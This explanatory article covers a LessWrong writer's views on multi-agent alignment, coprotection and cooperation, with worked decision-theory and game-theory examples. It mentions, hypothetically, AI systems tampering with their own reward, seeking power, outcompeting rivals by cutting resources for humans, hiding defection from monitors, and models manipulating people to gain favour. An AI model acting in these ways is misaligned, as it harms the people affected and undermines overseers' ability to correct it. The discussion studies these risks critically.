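# "The gears to ascension" on multi-agent alignment and cooperation

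## Who is "the gears to ascension", and what have they posted on LessWrong?

"The gears to ascension" is the pseudonym of a writer who has been active on the website LessWrong since at least 2018 and writes mostly about AI safety. Their main claim is that nobody can make AI safe without resolving conflict among all agents, human and artificial. They have argued for it piecemeal, largely in comments on other people's posts.

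LessWrong is a self-described "community blog devoted to refining the art of rationality", and much of its discussion is about AI. The Alignment Forum is a smaller companion site for technical work on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what the people affected by it want or value. Its posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma; votes from users with more karma count for more. Many comment threads have a second vote for agreement, so a comment can earn karma for being useful even if voters disagree with it.

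Two formats matter for this writer. A linkpost mainly points readers to a work published elsewhere. A shortform, which the site now labels "quick takes", is one user's running page of brief notes. On the user Kross's page, for instance, only Kross can start a thread, though others can reply.

In *thought*, posted in September 2018 when LessWrong had no format for short posts, the gears to ascension (2018) blamed the site's poor "epistemic health" on a shortage of them. They wanted a feed of half-finished ideas that people could improve together. They argued that an authoritative post is one person doing all the work, whereas "a lengthy discussion thread is progress". A user called quanticle replied that endless feeds reward stimulation over reasoning, and that a post which leaves readers nothing to add is a success. One of the site's developers, jimrandomh, said the team was already planning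 something similar. Another developer, habryka, expected shorter content to attract more readers but thought it very unlikely that long posts would stop being the main format. The gears to ascension wrote in the thread, "I don't want upvotes. I want discussion", and the post finished with 0 karma and 27 comments.

Their profile opens with the wish that "literally every human" could travel to space regularly and have a clean, comfortable Earth to return to, which they consider unlikely at present. In a few lines of verse, they extend this hope to all biological life, which might end disease and live in harmony for the first time. They ask readers to criticise them eagerly, and say they try to follow Crocker's rules, which release others from the duty to be polite to them, but sometimes fail. They also ask people to share fewer ideas that would make current AI more useful. They give no real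 name or employer, mention only some past software jobs, and state that as of December 2024 they were under no confidentiality agreement about AI.

### The posts

The best list of what the gears to ascension has posted is *Stuff I found online*, a LessWrong sequence (an ordered set of posts) that they began in 2023 and that had 16 entries by November 2025. They describe it as material not well enough known in the "inter-agency safety/ai safety community". "Inter-agency safety" is their own coinage or close to it, and suggests multi-agent safety, which means preventing harm that arises from how several agents, human or AI, act on one another, as well as harm from one system's goals.

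The entries cover a range of subjects. Two concern what makes something an agent: a paper on when one can interpret a physical system as acting on incomplete information (13 karma), and a call for submissions to an artificial-life conference on "(In)human Values and Artificial Agency" (29). Three concern learning systems, including one on Geoffrey Hinton's idea that efficient analog hardware might learn in place and be impossible to copy (12). Cooperation and conflict come up in a paper on decision theory (30), in an essay against building a benevolent ruling AI (22), and more loosely in an essay on the decline of social media, which got 1 karma and 14 comments. Other entries include two collections of videos, a guide to reading papers in three passes (37), a pointer to a search engine (25), some hunches about information and biology, and a malware warning for players of modded Minecraft.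 The latest entry, from autumn 2025, links to a manifesto on AI consciousness (13).

Nine of the 16 entries scored 13 or less. The two highest scores went to practical aids, the reading guide and a list of videos for building intuition, which reached 72. Karma on entries like these measures whether readers found a link useful, and is poor evidence of whether they accept the poster's views about conflict among agents, which the sequence mostly doesn't argue for.

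The first entry in the sequence is the writer's shortform page, which had 6 karma and 315 comments in November 2025, about two thirds of all the comments on the 16 entries. They mentioned elsewhere on the site that they kept a collection of links to YouTube channels of academic talks on this page. As in the rest of their record, part of what they do is find other people's material, and they tend to recommend it before vetting it.

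### How they comment

They are open about how much care went into a comment. They labeled one "informed speculation dictated to phone in excitement; lit search needed". In other comments, such as an exchange with the alignment researcher Alex Turner, they try to work out what somebody else meant.

Reinforcement learning scores a system's behaviour with a number, the reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers disagree about whether the trained system will try to obtain reward or will merely have the habits that reward happened to strengthen. The difference matters because a system that tried to obtain reward might interfere with its own scoring. Turner, who holds that the system need not adopt reward as its goal, had objected to a speaker who said that reinforcement learning trains reward maximisers. In *All of the gears to ascension's Comments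 + Replies*, the gears to ascension suspected a "communication error", though they ended the comment with "Maybe." On their reading, the speaker meant that training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible, while Turner meant that the policy it finds need not have reward as its goal, so both could be right.

Turner did not accept the reconciliation. As Turner remembered the talk, the speaker had confidently claimed that trained policies would by default maximise reward even outside the situations they had trained on, and on the next slide had cited a paper defending a very strong version of that view. The speaker later seemed to back away from the claim, which Turner found inconsistent with the slides. People do confuse what training selects for with what the trained system pursues, but Turner's account of this particular speaker is better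 supported.

A similar attempt went better in a discussion of "simulators", the idea that a language model is best understood as simulating the situations its text describes. They took the claim to be that the model learns a general engine for how text unfolds, not that it learns the physics of the real world. The person who replied confirmed this and added that knowledge of microscopic physics would be useless for most text anyway, because the text does not determine the microscopic state.

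They have also criticised work without having an alternative to offer. They once called a model's safety evaluation shallow because it hardly covered jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to make a model misbehave. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing from inside OpenAI, replied that the company was well aware that tens of millions of users would find more faults than any in-house team, and asked The gears to ascension what their point was. They seem to have answered a request for improvements by saying that having no answer ready was itself a significant part of the answer, though the link between that request and the reply is inferred from the wording.

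They were more demanding of Andy E. Williams, who in January 2025 posted an essay arguing that AI safety needs "fractal intelligence", a form of decentralised collective problem-solving whose power grows faster than the number of participants. Williams's replies identify them as the critic. They granted that the subject had some substance and that the post did not deserve mass downvotes. But they called the term "buzzword bingo" and said the mathematics under it was mundane, since any dynamical system with a Lyapunov exponent above 1 (a measure of how fast nearby starting points drift apart) traces a fractal shape. That claim is a little loose, because the usual threshold for chaos is an exponent above 0, and chaos does not always produce a fractal. They asked for a version with real mathematics and no ChatGPT prose, and for summaries of the whole point in 10, 50 and 200 words.

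Williams offered to send the algorithm privately and asked whether insisting on mathematics might shut out other kinds of insight. The gears to ascension then gave the discussion to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and posted its critique, a request for pseudocode, numerical predictions about scaling, experiments and conditions under which the theory would fail. Williams answered with an assessment from ChatGPT. By then the two were largely exchanging chatbot output, which served neither of them well, but Williams had not met the original request. That request was reasonable, because if a group's abilities grow faster than its size, they must grow at some rate. The same standard applies to the gears to ascension's own claims about conflict among agents, which are seldom mathematical either.

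### A linkpost and its thread

In *Found Paper*, posted on 27 November 2023, the gears to ascension (2023) shared a long decision theory paper that they had not finished checking. They explained that few papers cite the original work on the theory, and that they preferred sharing this one to having it "sitting open in a tab forever". The paper is relevant to cooperation because it is about whether agents who reason alike can trust each other without contracts or threats.

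The paper was not new. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, compared rival accounts of rational choice, and revised the text in April 2021. All of them score an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. They part ways over which probability to use:

- Evidential decision theory uses P(outcome | action), the probability of the outcome given that the agent takes the action. It treats the choice as a piece of news about the world.
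- Causal decision theory uses P(outcome | do(action)). The "do" means that the agent imagines reaching in and setting the action, while everything the action does not cause stays as it was.
- Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, uses P(outcome | do(FDT(x) = action)), where x is the problem and FDT(x) is the output of the agent's own decision procedure. Anything else that depends on that procedure, such as the choice of an exact copy or the forecast of someone who has studied the agent, changes along with it.

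Newcomb's problem shows the difference. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take it along with a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. A causal agent reasons that the money is already there or not, takes both boxes, and averages $11,000. Evidential and functional agents take only the closed box and average $990,000.

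Topper thinks evidential theory fails in other cases too. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent still abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the gene. With Topper's numbers, it values smoking at −60 and abstaining at −26. Topper left evidential agents out of the simulations, citing such problems and the theory's unpopularity. The main competitors were functional and causal agents, alongside some simpler types. In each generation, the agents played many rounds, then 1% of the population reproduced and 1% died. High scorers were more likely to reproduce and low scorers more likely to die. Another 0.1% switched to a random type.

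The first game was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 points each, and two defectors get 4 each. When a defector faces a cooperator, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Causal agents always defect in a single round, so unconditional defectors represented them. Before choosing, each agent received a signal of its opponent's type that was right 90% of the time. Functional agents cooperated when the signal showed another functional agent and defected otherwise, even when it showed an unconditional cooperator. When each type made up a third of the population, the expected score per round was 6.8 for functional agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. Functional agents went on to dominate a population of 10,000. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never cooperated and did no better than defectors, but they began to win when it was right about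 65% of the time.

Topper also started with defectors in an overwhelming majority. Functional agents still took over within 1,500 generations, which Topper reads as evidence that they can invade a causal population. That seems too generous, because without mutation the ratio stayed at about nine to one, and the functional agents began cooperating with one another only once the two groups were roughly equal in size. Random mutation pushes any two types toward equal numbers regardless of how well each performs, so it probably caused most of the functional agents' early growth.

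The second game is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent sees the money before choosing. Functional agents still leave the smaller sum, because an agent with that policy more often finds the big box full. The policy earns more on average when (2p − 1) × High exceeds p × Low, where p is the predictor's accuracy and High and Low are the two rewards. With rewards of 10,000 and 1,000 and 99% accuracy, functional agents quickly displaced causal ones. With random rewards and accuracies, they did so in three of six runs.

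In the last game, agents picked a number between 0 and 100, aiming for two thirds of the average guess. In a population of equal parts random, causal and functional agents, the causal agents guessed 23.68 and the functional agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly two thirds of the average. The population settled at about 78% functional and 22% causal. This result depends a good deal on Topper's decision to program the causal agents to ignore one another when estimating the average, which Topper concedes made their behaviour "perhaps rather shallow".

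The linkpost drew 47 comments, 21 of them by one user, jacob_cannell, who first complained that the paper tested functional decision theory only against the "obviously inferior" causal one. jacob_cannell said that people in machine learning just assume evidential theory, and that it handles every case correctly. Another commenter, Heighn, offered a counterexample. An honest predictor sends a homeowner a letter only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or it has termites and the homeowner will not pay. An evidential agent who gets the letter pays, because paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Heighn objected that a willingness to pay affects only whether the letter comes, not whether the house has termites. jacob_cannell took the letter's arrival as given and argued that homeowners who receive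 it and pay have houses without termites.

JBlack illustrated the issue with a simpler example. A transparent box holds either $1 or $100, and the agent may take the money or leave it. A predictor filled the box in advance. If it predicted that the agent would take $1, it put in $1 with 99% probability and $100 otherwise. If it predicted that the agent would leave $1, it reversed the odds. An evidential agent takes whatever is in the box, because some money is better than none, and averages $1.99 (0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $100). A functional agent chooses a rule for both cases, which is to leave $1 and take $100, and averages $99 (0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $0).

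jacob_cannell replied that the comparison is unfair. Someone already looking at $1 gains a dollar by taking it, and the functional agent gives that dollar up. Someone who has not yet looked can also do well under evidential theory, by making a binding commitment to leave $1. jacob_cannell therefore argued that the functional agent wins only because JBlack has given it an extra move without saying so. JBlack answered that the agent needs no extra move, because the theory applies to whole strategies and recommends leaving the dollar. Tapatakt pointed to cases in which commitment is impossible, or in which the agent learns the rules only after seeing the box. Tapatakt said that faulting the functional agent for losing when it sees $1 is like preferring a bet that wins on a six to one that wins on one through five, because the first does better when a six comes up.

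jacob_cannell and Tapatakt nearly agreed that functional decision theory amounts to a universal advance commitment, which an evidential agent could adopt if it were beneficial. jacob_cannell treated whether it is beneficial as a separate question, because an agent that knows nothing yet might equally meet a predictor that punishes such commitments. They disagree about whether to judge the outcome from before or after the agent looks in the box. Tapatakt's argument is stronger for an agent that will face this predictor and has no chance to commit, though that does not show that the policy wins in every environment.

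The gears to ascension had asked for thoughts on "this paper in particular", and complained that the debate seemed "to have ignored the paper I was sharing". They were mostly right. The opening remark, that the simulations lacked evidential agents, was fair, but nobody discussed the simulations after that. Yet Topper's transparent-box game has nearly the same structure as JBlack's example, and an evidential agent in it would take both boxes, as a causal agent does. Adding evidential agents would have given the commenters numbers to argue over, but it might not have settled the debate, because selection in the simulation rewards average payoff across all encounters, the measure that jacob_cannell rejected.

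## Why do they hold that AI safety requires ending conflict between all beings?

The gears to ascension made the claim most directly in a comment on an essay by Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico. In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), Miller complained that alignment researchers usually picture an AI serving either one user or all of humanity, when many systems will serve groups in between, whose members want partly different things. A household robot might answer to two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's, and it can't always please them all. An AI advising an army platoon might learn its goals from a lieutenant and a few sergeants, who agree about winning and staying alive but differ over careers and risk. It might not consider the enemy soldiers or the few thousand civilians nearby at all.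 Miller concluded that as long as people are not aligned with one another, it will be very hard to align any AI with "humans in general".

The gears to ascension agreed and went further. They argued that a strongly superintelligent AI is safe when it finds actions that satisfy the preferences, values or needs of as many agents as possible. They left open whether "agents" covers only humans or also mammals and other life. They described the task as constraint satisfaction, which means looking for a solution that meets every requirement on a list, rather than the one with the highest total score. They did not spell out the next step, but presumably it is that some requirements exclude each other. If two states each insist on holding the same territory, no action can satisfy both, however capable the AI, until somebody changes the situation or the requirements. That would explain their conclusion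 that a full solution requires "fully and completely solving conflict between all beings".

The conclusion goes further than the premise. Satisfying as many agents as possible may still leave some unsatisfied, which solving conflict completely would rule out. The word "fully" partly explains the difference, since they were describing a perfect solution to the hardest version of the problem. Read that way, the claim is fairly plausible, but it does not show that humanity must end all conflict merely to survive advanced AI.

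Two other people in the thread had less ambitious goals. One, whom Miller addresses as Charlie, thought an AI could do the many things that would please almost everyone, such as curing cancer, and leave impossible demands unmet. Miller doubted that much agreement like this exists, because even longevity research struggles to get government funding. The other, Slider, objected that nobody yet knows how to make an AI reliably serve even one person. Slider compared arguing about whom it should serve to arguing about a rocket's destination before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. This is a good reason to doubt that conflict is the whole problem, since a world at peace could still build an AI that pursues something no one wants.

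### The proposed means, and Miller's objection

The gears to ascension put much of their hope in giving each agent more usable resources. They would not have been surprised if most of the solution were "a really big power plant" or something equally simple. They also imagined a series of game-theoretic proofs that would show every military in the world how to become stronger on its own while moving towards the least conflict. These proofs would have to be understandable to the humans in command. In the meantime, they expected AI to be useful as a mediator that maps the available trade-offs and explains them to people with conflicting preferences. They also recommended research on collective intelligence and cooperative game theory.

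More energy would ease conflicts over energy and things made with it, but would do less for conflicts over rank or a particular holy site. The proofs face a similar difficulty, because armies often want to be stronger than their rivals, and two rivals cannot both be stronger than each other. For both to get what they want, "stronger" would have to mean better defended. The gears to ascension may have intended this, as they also called for "effectively-perfect defense analysis". Even then, a proof would persuade only commanders whose aims matched its assumptions.

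The gears to ascension labelled this comment informed speculation, so it is better read as a direction for research than as a worked-out position. They returned to the idea in their December 2024 profile notice. There they ask people to share fewer ideas about current AI, but make an exception for insights into "the meta-problem of inter-being misalignment". Such an insight must help enough to outweigh the competitive advantage it gives to organisations, whether led by humans or AIs.

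Miller replied that their claim was "exactly my worry". Where organisms breed freely and resources are limited, natural selection will preserve various kinds of self-interest, which lead to conflict. Full alignment with humanity would require humanity to become a single superorganism without internal conflicts, and Miller did not think evolution could produce one. This argument also counts against the power plant, because a growing population can use up any fixed increase in resources.

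The answer to Miller is unsigned, but its place in the exchange suggests that the gears to ascension wrote it. They thought evolution could continue, but that some of its paths had to close, mainly those on which one lineage succeeds by destroying others. That would require a trustworthy map of which strategies are permanently unacceptable, and the map should rule out as few behaviours as possible. They conceded that a closed system stays stable for long only if growth slows. They considered evolution "effectively guaranteed" to eventually produce agents that are so good at game theory that they never fight another war, and that in some respects act as one agent. They were unsure whether anything significant of today's life would be left by then.

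This answers part of the objection. People with different interests can live together if they gain nothing by harming each other, so Miller probably asks too much in requiring a superorganism. But someone would have to enforce the limits on growth and the bans on certain strategies, and the reply doesn't specify who. It also contains no argument that would justify "effectively guaranteed".

### Coprotection

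They call the kind of cooperation they want "coprotection", in which each agent works to preserve the other agents' values as well as its own. This is more demanding than trade, since two traders can both profit without caring whether the other survives. Elsewhere in Miller's thread, a commenter who is probably the gears to ascension, since they use the same term, wrote that AI must be able to protect every culture from every other culture. By "culture" they meant any information process that preserves itself, including individual people and even bacteria.

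Someone asked whether this protection would extend to Sparta, or to the Aztecs and their human sacrifices. The gears to ascension answered that a large group may need to protect very small cultures, such as individuals, from medium-sized ones. The group should negotiate the smallest change that makes the offending culture friendlier to others and still leaves it distinct. They also thought that a "global cooperation group" should stop a sadist who wants conflict for its own sake. Ending conflict between all beings therefore requires overriding some preferences, and coprotection alone does not settle the hard question of which ones.

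### Can cooperators win?

The expectation that cooperation wins in the long run also appears in their response to Ivan Vendrov, a former Anthropic employee who works on collective intelligence. In the post *Cooperators are more powerful than agents*, Vendrov questioned the common assumption that entities which plan and seek power will outcompete the rest. Vendrov roughly measured power by biomass, the amount of living matter that a species controls. Bacteria, plants and fungi account for more than 99% of it, but Vendrov set them aside as too slow or too simple to compare with animals. Humans make up about half the biomass of large animals, and highly social insects such as ants and termites make up most insect biomass despite being only 2% of insect species. Both groups cooperate in very large numbers, and the insects do so without being able to plan.

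Humans plan as well as cooperate, so their success can't show which matters more. Another problem is that, by Vendrov's own figures, most of the remaining large-animal biomass is livestock, whose lives and deaths humans control.

A comment under the post makes a similar point, and its use of "coprotection" again suggests that the gears to ascension wrote it. They agreed with Vendrov's thesis but warned that members of a group can cooperate to defect against outsiders, even outsiders who cooperate well. Their examples were a military against the rest of humanity, humanity against its cows and chickens, and a superintelligence built from many components against humanity.

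They forecast that "semicooperators" would eventually win nearly the entire universe. A semicooperator cooperates by default, responds to defection and can forgive it. They cited simulations of evolution in which such strategies usually prevail, though groups that defect against outsiders can persist for a long time and do serious damage. They considered a fully cooperative network almost guaranteed eventually "for efficiency reasons". They also hoped to teach AI agents early on that helping to resolve conflicts makes the agents' own aims more durable. Such an agent would use a limited share of the universe's usable energy according to its own tastes and leave the rest to others. One person replied that even if universal cooperation were the goal, the fastest route to it might not relieve human frustrations first, or at all.

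The simulations they mention descend from the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can reward and punish each other. *The Early Christian Strategy*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts that the winner was tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It also won a second tournament designed to beat it. A variant that sometimes forgives can do better still, particularly when players make mistakes.

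The following example, which is this reference's own, shows how far this supports the forecast. In each round, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. When two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, they take turns punishing each other until another mistake interrupts them, averaging 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by forgiving a defection with some probability g, but a player who forgives too often can be exploited. Against a generous player, defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 + 3g over the two rounds, compared with 6 for cooperating in both. Defecting therefore earns more once g exceeds 1/3, so a generous player can safely forgive up to one defection in three. At that rate, a mistake leads to only two retaliations on average.

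So far this favours semicooperators. But suppose two groups cooperate only with their own members, and everyone meets everyone else at random. If the first group makes up a share p of the population, its members average 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Members of the second group average 3 − 2p. The larger group scores higher, even if it is no fairer or wiser than the other. With a 60% share, the first group averages 2.2 and the second 1.8. If higher scorers leave more successors, the larger group keeps growing until the smaller one disappears.

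Generosity towards outsiders can make matters worse. Suppose the second group plays generous tit-for-tat with everyone, forgiving one defection in three, while the first still defects against all outsiders. Over a long series of meetings between the two, a member of the first group averages about 2.33 points a round and a member of the second about 0.67. The first group then does better once it exceeds two ninths of the population, or about 22%. The second group can restore the threshold to one half if it stops forgiving a group that never reciprocates, but then whichever group is larger still does better.

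The forecast therefore needs another premise, and they offer efficiency. Everyone would get 3 points if the groups merged, more than either gets while both exist, but the larger group can also reach 3 points by outlasting the smaller one. Efficiency is a reason to expect that the survivors will cooperate, but much less reason to expect that humans, or any other weaker group, will be among them. To support that second expectation, one would need to show that the stronger side loses less by merging than by waiting or attacking, or that it cares about the weaker side.

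### Boundaries and enforcement

Another commenter on Vendrov's post doubted that cooperation had ever existed without a boundary. In every case the commenter could think of, including complex cells, tribes and colonies, cooperators formed a bounded group that competed fiercely with outsiders, and the commenter saw no obvious way to extend cooperation across the boundary. The author answered that symbiosis between species is common. Symbiosis shows that such cooperation is possible, but each partner usually supplies something the other needs, and people may have little to offer a far more capable AI. The same commenter worried that "cooperation" might just mean compliance, since a hammer does whatever its user wants, including cracking a skull. In reply, the author agreed that cooperation can win only among entities able to punish defectors.

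This requirement is a problem when one side is much weaker. In a separate LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that defection is the best strategy without laws, contracts or other enforcement. Animals can't hold humans to a bargain, and humans couldn't hold a superhuman AI to one either. Pets are the exception, but they live well because their owners choose to treat them well, and the human equivalent would be a benevolent totalitarianism. The claim about defection is too strong, because retaliation can enforce cooperation in repeated games. But retaliation only works if it harms the other side, so the argument still holds for unequal parties.

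The same commenter later withdrew part of this. Developers can inspect an AI's internals, reward good behaviour and adjust the system directly during training, none of which animals could do to humans. The commenter now thought that cooperation with AI was achievable without enforcement and that the comparison with animals was almost worthless, but still expected democracy to decay under aligned AI. The revision is reasonable, and it makes cooperation depend on ordinary alignment rather than game theory, which counts somewhat against treating conflict among all beings as the core of AI safety.

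Vendrov later extended the case for cooperation to more intelligent agents, pointing to the Persian and Roman empires, which built large coalitions partly by tolerating local religions and customs, at least among peoples who surrendered. Vendrov suggested that well-coordinated coalitions of AIs might also detect power-seekers early and destroy them. Vendrov did not expect doom by default, but conceded that such a coalition might respect human values no more than people respect the values of ants.

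### Would competition among AIs preserve human values?

In a talk at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge was more hopeful, arguing that societies of AIs might arrive at values similar to ours for similar reasons. He said human values came out of fierce competition. Groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't, so evolution favoured affection and friendship, along with the anger that moves people to punish cheats. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as justice and duty. His argument responds to a common fear that if many AIs compete hard enough, those that spend anything on kindness or beauty will lose to those that spend everything on growth.

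Millidge attached conditions, however. The agents need roughly equal power, something to gain from one another and ways to stop cheating. They must also remember past behaviour and communicate well. They must be unable to calculate the best move in every situation, because rules such as "do not steal" are shortcuts for agents that can't. AIs with enough computing power might cooperate whenever it benefited them and have no such values, which would fall well short of coprotection.

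Equal power is the condition that matters most for people. Millidge noted that even the strongest agent can be weaker than all the others together, which makes coalitions possible. But AIs could also copy themselves, share their thoughts directly and merge into "super-minds", and Millidge thought the world might drift towards a single super-mind. Its values might still be a compromise, because minds would join only if it offered them something they cared about. That protects the minds it wants to recruit. Millidge had no firm answer for humans, but suggested making as many AIs as possible at least roughly aligned and connecting human brains more directly to AI systems.

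The AI safety advocate plex and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, disagreed about similar questions in a published conversation. They discussed Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly superior AIs called Minds look after humans. Plex expected that if such Minds competed for power, those that devoted fewer resources to humans would gradually outcompete the others. If a rule required each ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would meet it with as few resources as possible. Plex thought the Minds could avoid this only if they agreed on values worth protecting and jointly punished any Mind that defected. Tang accepted this, so both thought cooperation needs enforcement among the most powerful agents.

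Tang and Plex disagreed about how to get there. Tang wanted to start by aligning existing systems, such as the algorithms that recommend content, and use them to help communities coordinate. The communities would then create "Kamis", local AI stewards that each care only about their own community. Plex liked every step but the last, arguing that a capable system with some control over its own development would tend to seek more influence, and that companies would earn more from AIs without such limits. Tang pointed out that manufacturers had stopped making Freon, a refrigerant that damages the ozone layer. Plex replied that reasonably good substitutes had made this cheap, and knew of no case where anyone had held back a technology as important to economies and strategy as AI. Tang countered that governments had set the deadline for Freon before substitutes were viable at scale, and that most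 AI manufacturers would at least say they supported limiting harm. Plex thought that saying so would not stop someone from building an AI without limits if it could outcompete the rest.

Plex also argued that concealing a move towards unrestrained competition is much easier than detecting one. If so, tit-for-tat works poorly, because a player can't respond to a defection it doesn't notice. Similarly, in Topper's simulations, cooperation was advantageous only when agents could recognise each other's type well enough. Millidge thought that AIs might be unusually good at monitoring, since they could read one another's code and internal states. This would help AIs trust each other, but it wouldn't help people much unless they could make sense of the same information.

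Near the end of the conversation, Tang suggested that well-coordinated communities might find that they could not safely build the next generation of AI and decide to stop. Plex agreed that this would count as a win. Afterwards, plex still thought that strong AI agents would first require a theory of alignment that holds at any level of capability, but considered Tang's work on coordination among the most useful approaches to getting one.

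## What relation between people and AIs do they propose instead of a ruling AI?

A ruler AI has, or could take, final authority over people, even if it uses that authority for their good. The gears to ascension would rather have people and AIs look after each other. In a discussion of alignment working both ways, a commenter wrote that, with almost any AI design, people will have to move some way towards the AI's goals before it will move towards theirs. The commenter is probably the gears to ascension, since they call the aim "agentic co-protection". They thought people would never fully control what an AI wants and don't need to, as long as they choose designs that have an acceptable influence on people and help against dangerous AIs.

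They used paperclips, the field's standard example of a worthless goal that an AI might pursue at everyone's expense. They didn't mind paperclips as long as no human or AI was lost and the work didn't take too much energy from more interesting things. They believe that in some futures both sides get "a meaningful and acceptable amount" of what they want. The AI's paperclips would then be a kind of art that other beings could value too.

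Whether such futures exist depends on what the AI wants. If its satisfaction levels off after the first few million paperclips, there are enough resources for everyone. But if it values every further paperclip as much as the last, each concession is a loss to it, and what it accepts will depend on how much it could take without anyone's consent.

Someone asked what a species as primitive as humans could offer an AI, and could think only of predictability. People are fairly stable and well documented, so an AI in a human civilisation can foresee the results of its plans. If that civilisation collapsed, the AI would face an unfamiliar world and other AIs reacting to it. This gives an AI a reason not to wreck society suddenly, but a weaker reason to keep people, because it could gradually replace them with something even more predictable.

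The reply, probably also by the gears to ascension, was that people would be "trading valuing each other's values" as well as offering goods. Trade lasts only while the goods are worth the price. Under coprotection, humans and the AI would come to value each other for their own sake, while keeping their own tastes. That relation could last even after people have nothing left to sell. But somebody must first get an AI to care about people this way, which is much of the ordinary alignment problem.

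They also expected AIs to be "very picky about us not overheating stuff", presumably because computers produce heat that they must shed. Given a long enough period of coprotection, people could upgrade their bodies to run "orders of magnitude cooler while otherwise being the same". They thought this would take a very strong and very aligned AI but was physically possible, though they gave no calculation. A resting body gives off roughly 100 watts, so a reduction of two orders of magnitude would leave 1 watt, and the brain alone uses about 20. People would need a very different kind of body, which doesn't fit well with "otherwise being the same". And if the upgrade requires an AI that is already friendly, it can't explain why the AI would be friendly in the first place.

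### Trading with ants

The same thread contains the remark that "we need to become able to trade with ants". A common objection to the hope that advanced AI will trade with humans is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, took this objection to mean that the strong can simply take whatever the weak have, and thought the argument broadly wrong.

Discussing the comparison, one commenter listed what trade with ants would require. People would have to be able to communicate with them easily, the ants would have to keep bargains and do some useful tasks reliably, and no technology could do those tasks with fewer resources. The commenter thought this last condition rules out trade between humans and a superintelligence, because a machine could do anything a person can with fewer resources. Someone else was more worried about keeping bargains, and thought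 that if an AI's offer amounted to "leave or die", perhaps 0.1% to 20% of people would try to sabotage it, even with no hope of winning.

Judging again by the word "co-protective", The gears to ascension apparently conceded that ants might not be the best workers. They still wanted people to give ants the fair share that ants could demand if they had the bargaining power, "because it could have been us who didn't". They hoped that a correct decision theory would justify this. They said such a theory should supply an explanation that would make a hostile AI want humans to flourish, without any other change to the AI, and that most very wealthy people would accept as a reason to share with the poor.

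Suppose two parties will divide 100 units, and neither knows yet which will be the stronger. Each can expect 50 whether the stronger takes everything or keeps 80 and gives away 20, so parties that care only about the average amount have no reason to agree to share. Parties with diminishing returns have a reason, because each additional unit is worth less to them. If a share is worth its square root, letting the stronger take everything has an expected value of 5 for each party, and sharing has one of about 6.7. But an AI that already knows it is the stronger loses by sharing. In JBlack's example of the transparent box, a predictor rewards agents for having the right policy, but nothing obviously rewards an AI in that way for sharing with people.

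They may also have written some comments on what people owe to current AI models, though the only evidence is the style and the argument. The commenter wanted to be able to promise that an aligned superintelligence would care about what today's models wanted too. They argued that a future superintelligence threatens those models' values much as it threatens human values, so both sides have a reason to work on alignment. The commenter had noticed that models seem to hold back less on alignment questions when told this, but called it "not a first line of defense". That observation is informal and doesn't show whether the models were sincere. One reader feared that people would end up rewarding whichever models were best at manipulating them.

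### The argument against a ruler

In November 2023, the gears to ascension (2023) shared Miya Perry's Palladium magazine essay *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea* (2023) in a linkpost titled *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*. Perry, an independent psychology researcher and executive coach, thinks that asking how to make AI benevolent already gives it moral agency that belongs to people. She argues that nobody can give an AI a complete statement of human values, because what people want depends on their surroundings, and the values they can put into words are products of experience, culture and "not a little trauma". She suspects that people search for a final answer because they fear that humans are too stupid, evil or insane to decide their own fate. She therefore thinks projects meant to protect people will tend to reduce their agency.

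Perry's alternative is a chatbot diary. A man called Jimmy comes home feeling terrible after a girl didn't laugh at his jokes. The chatbot asks him to name the mood, recall five or six other times he felt it, and look for what they had in common. It gives no advice. Gradually, he comes to see his belief that he isn't worth people's time as the product of a mental habit rather than a fact. The chatbot doesn't need to be an agent or have a theory of human values to do this.

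The gears to ascension added only one sentence of their own to a 30-point summary by Claude 2. They thought that, despite its title, the essay described how a good benevolent AI should work, by helping people to be curious about their own wants and values and to defend themselves against whatever would reduce their agency. The defence is largely their addition, since Jimmy's chatbot protects him from little except his own habits. An AI that helps defend people against others has to judge what threatens them and be powerful enough to make a difference, which brings back some of the difficulties Perry wanted to avoid.

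In the comments, mako yass argued that if Perry was right, a benevolent ruler would immediately hand power over to people with greatly enhanced abilities. mako yass added that a coordinated, mostly non-human centre was probably the only practical way to distribute those abilities fairly and peacefully. The gears to ascension replied that if a benevolent ruler would abolish its own position, most attempts to build one would probably produce a ruler that wasn't benevolent, so it seemed better never to design the AI as a ruler. This is a good argument, because a ruler hands power back only if its makers got its values right, and if they got them wrong, there may be nobody left who can correct it.

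mako yass expected developers to aim for something like "be good", and asked whether anyone would really try to give an AI the character of a dictator. "....?! yes?!" they answered, in what became the thread's highest-scoring comment. mako yass then thought of "a specific country" and seemed to concede.

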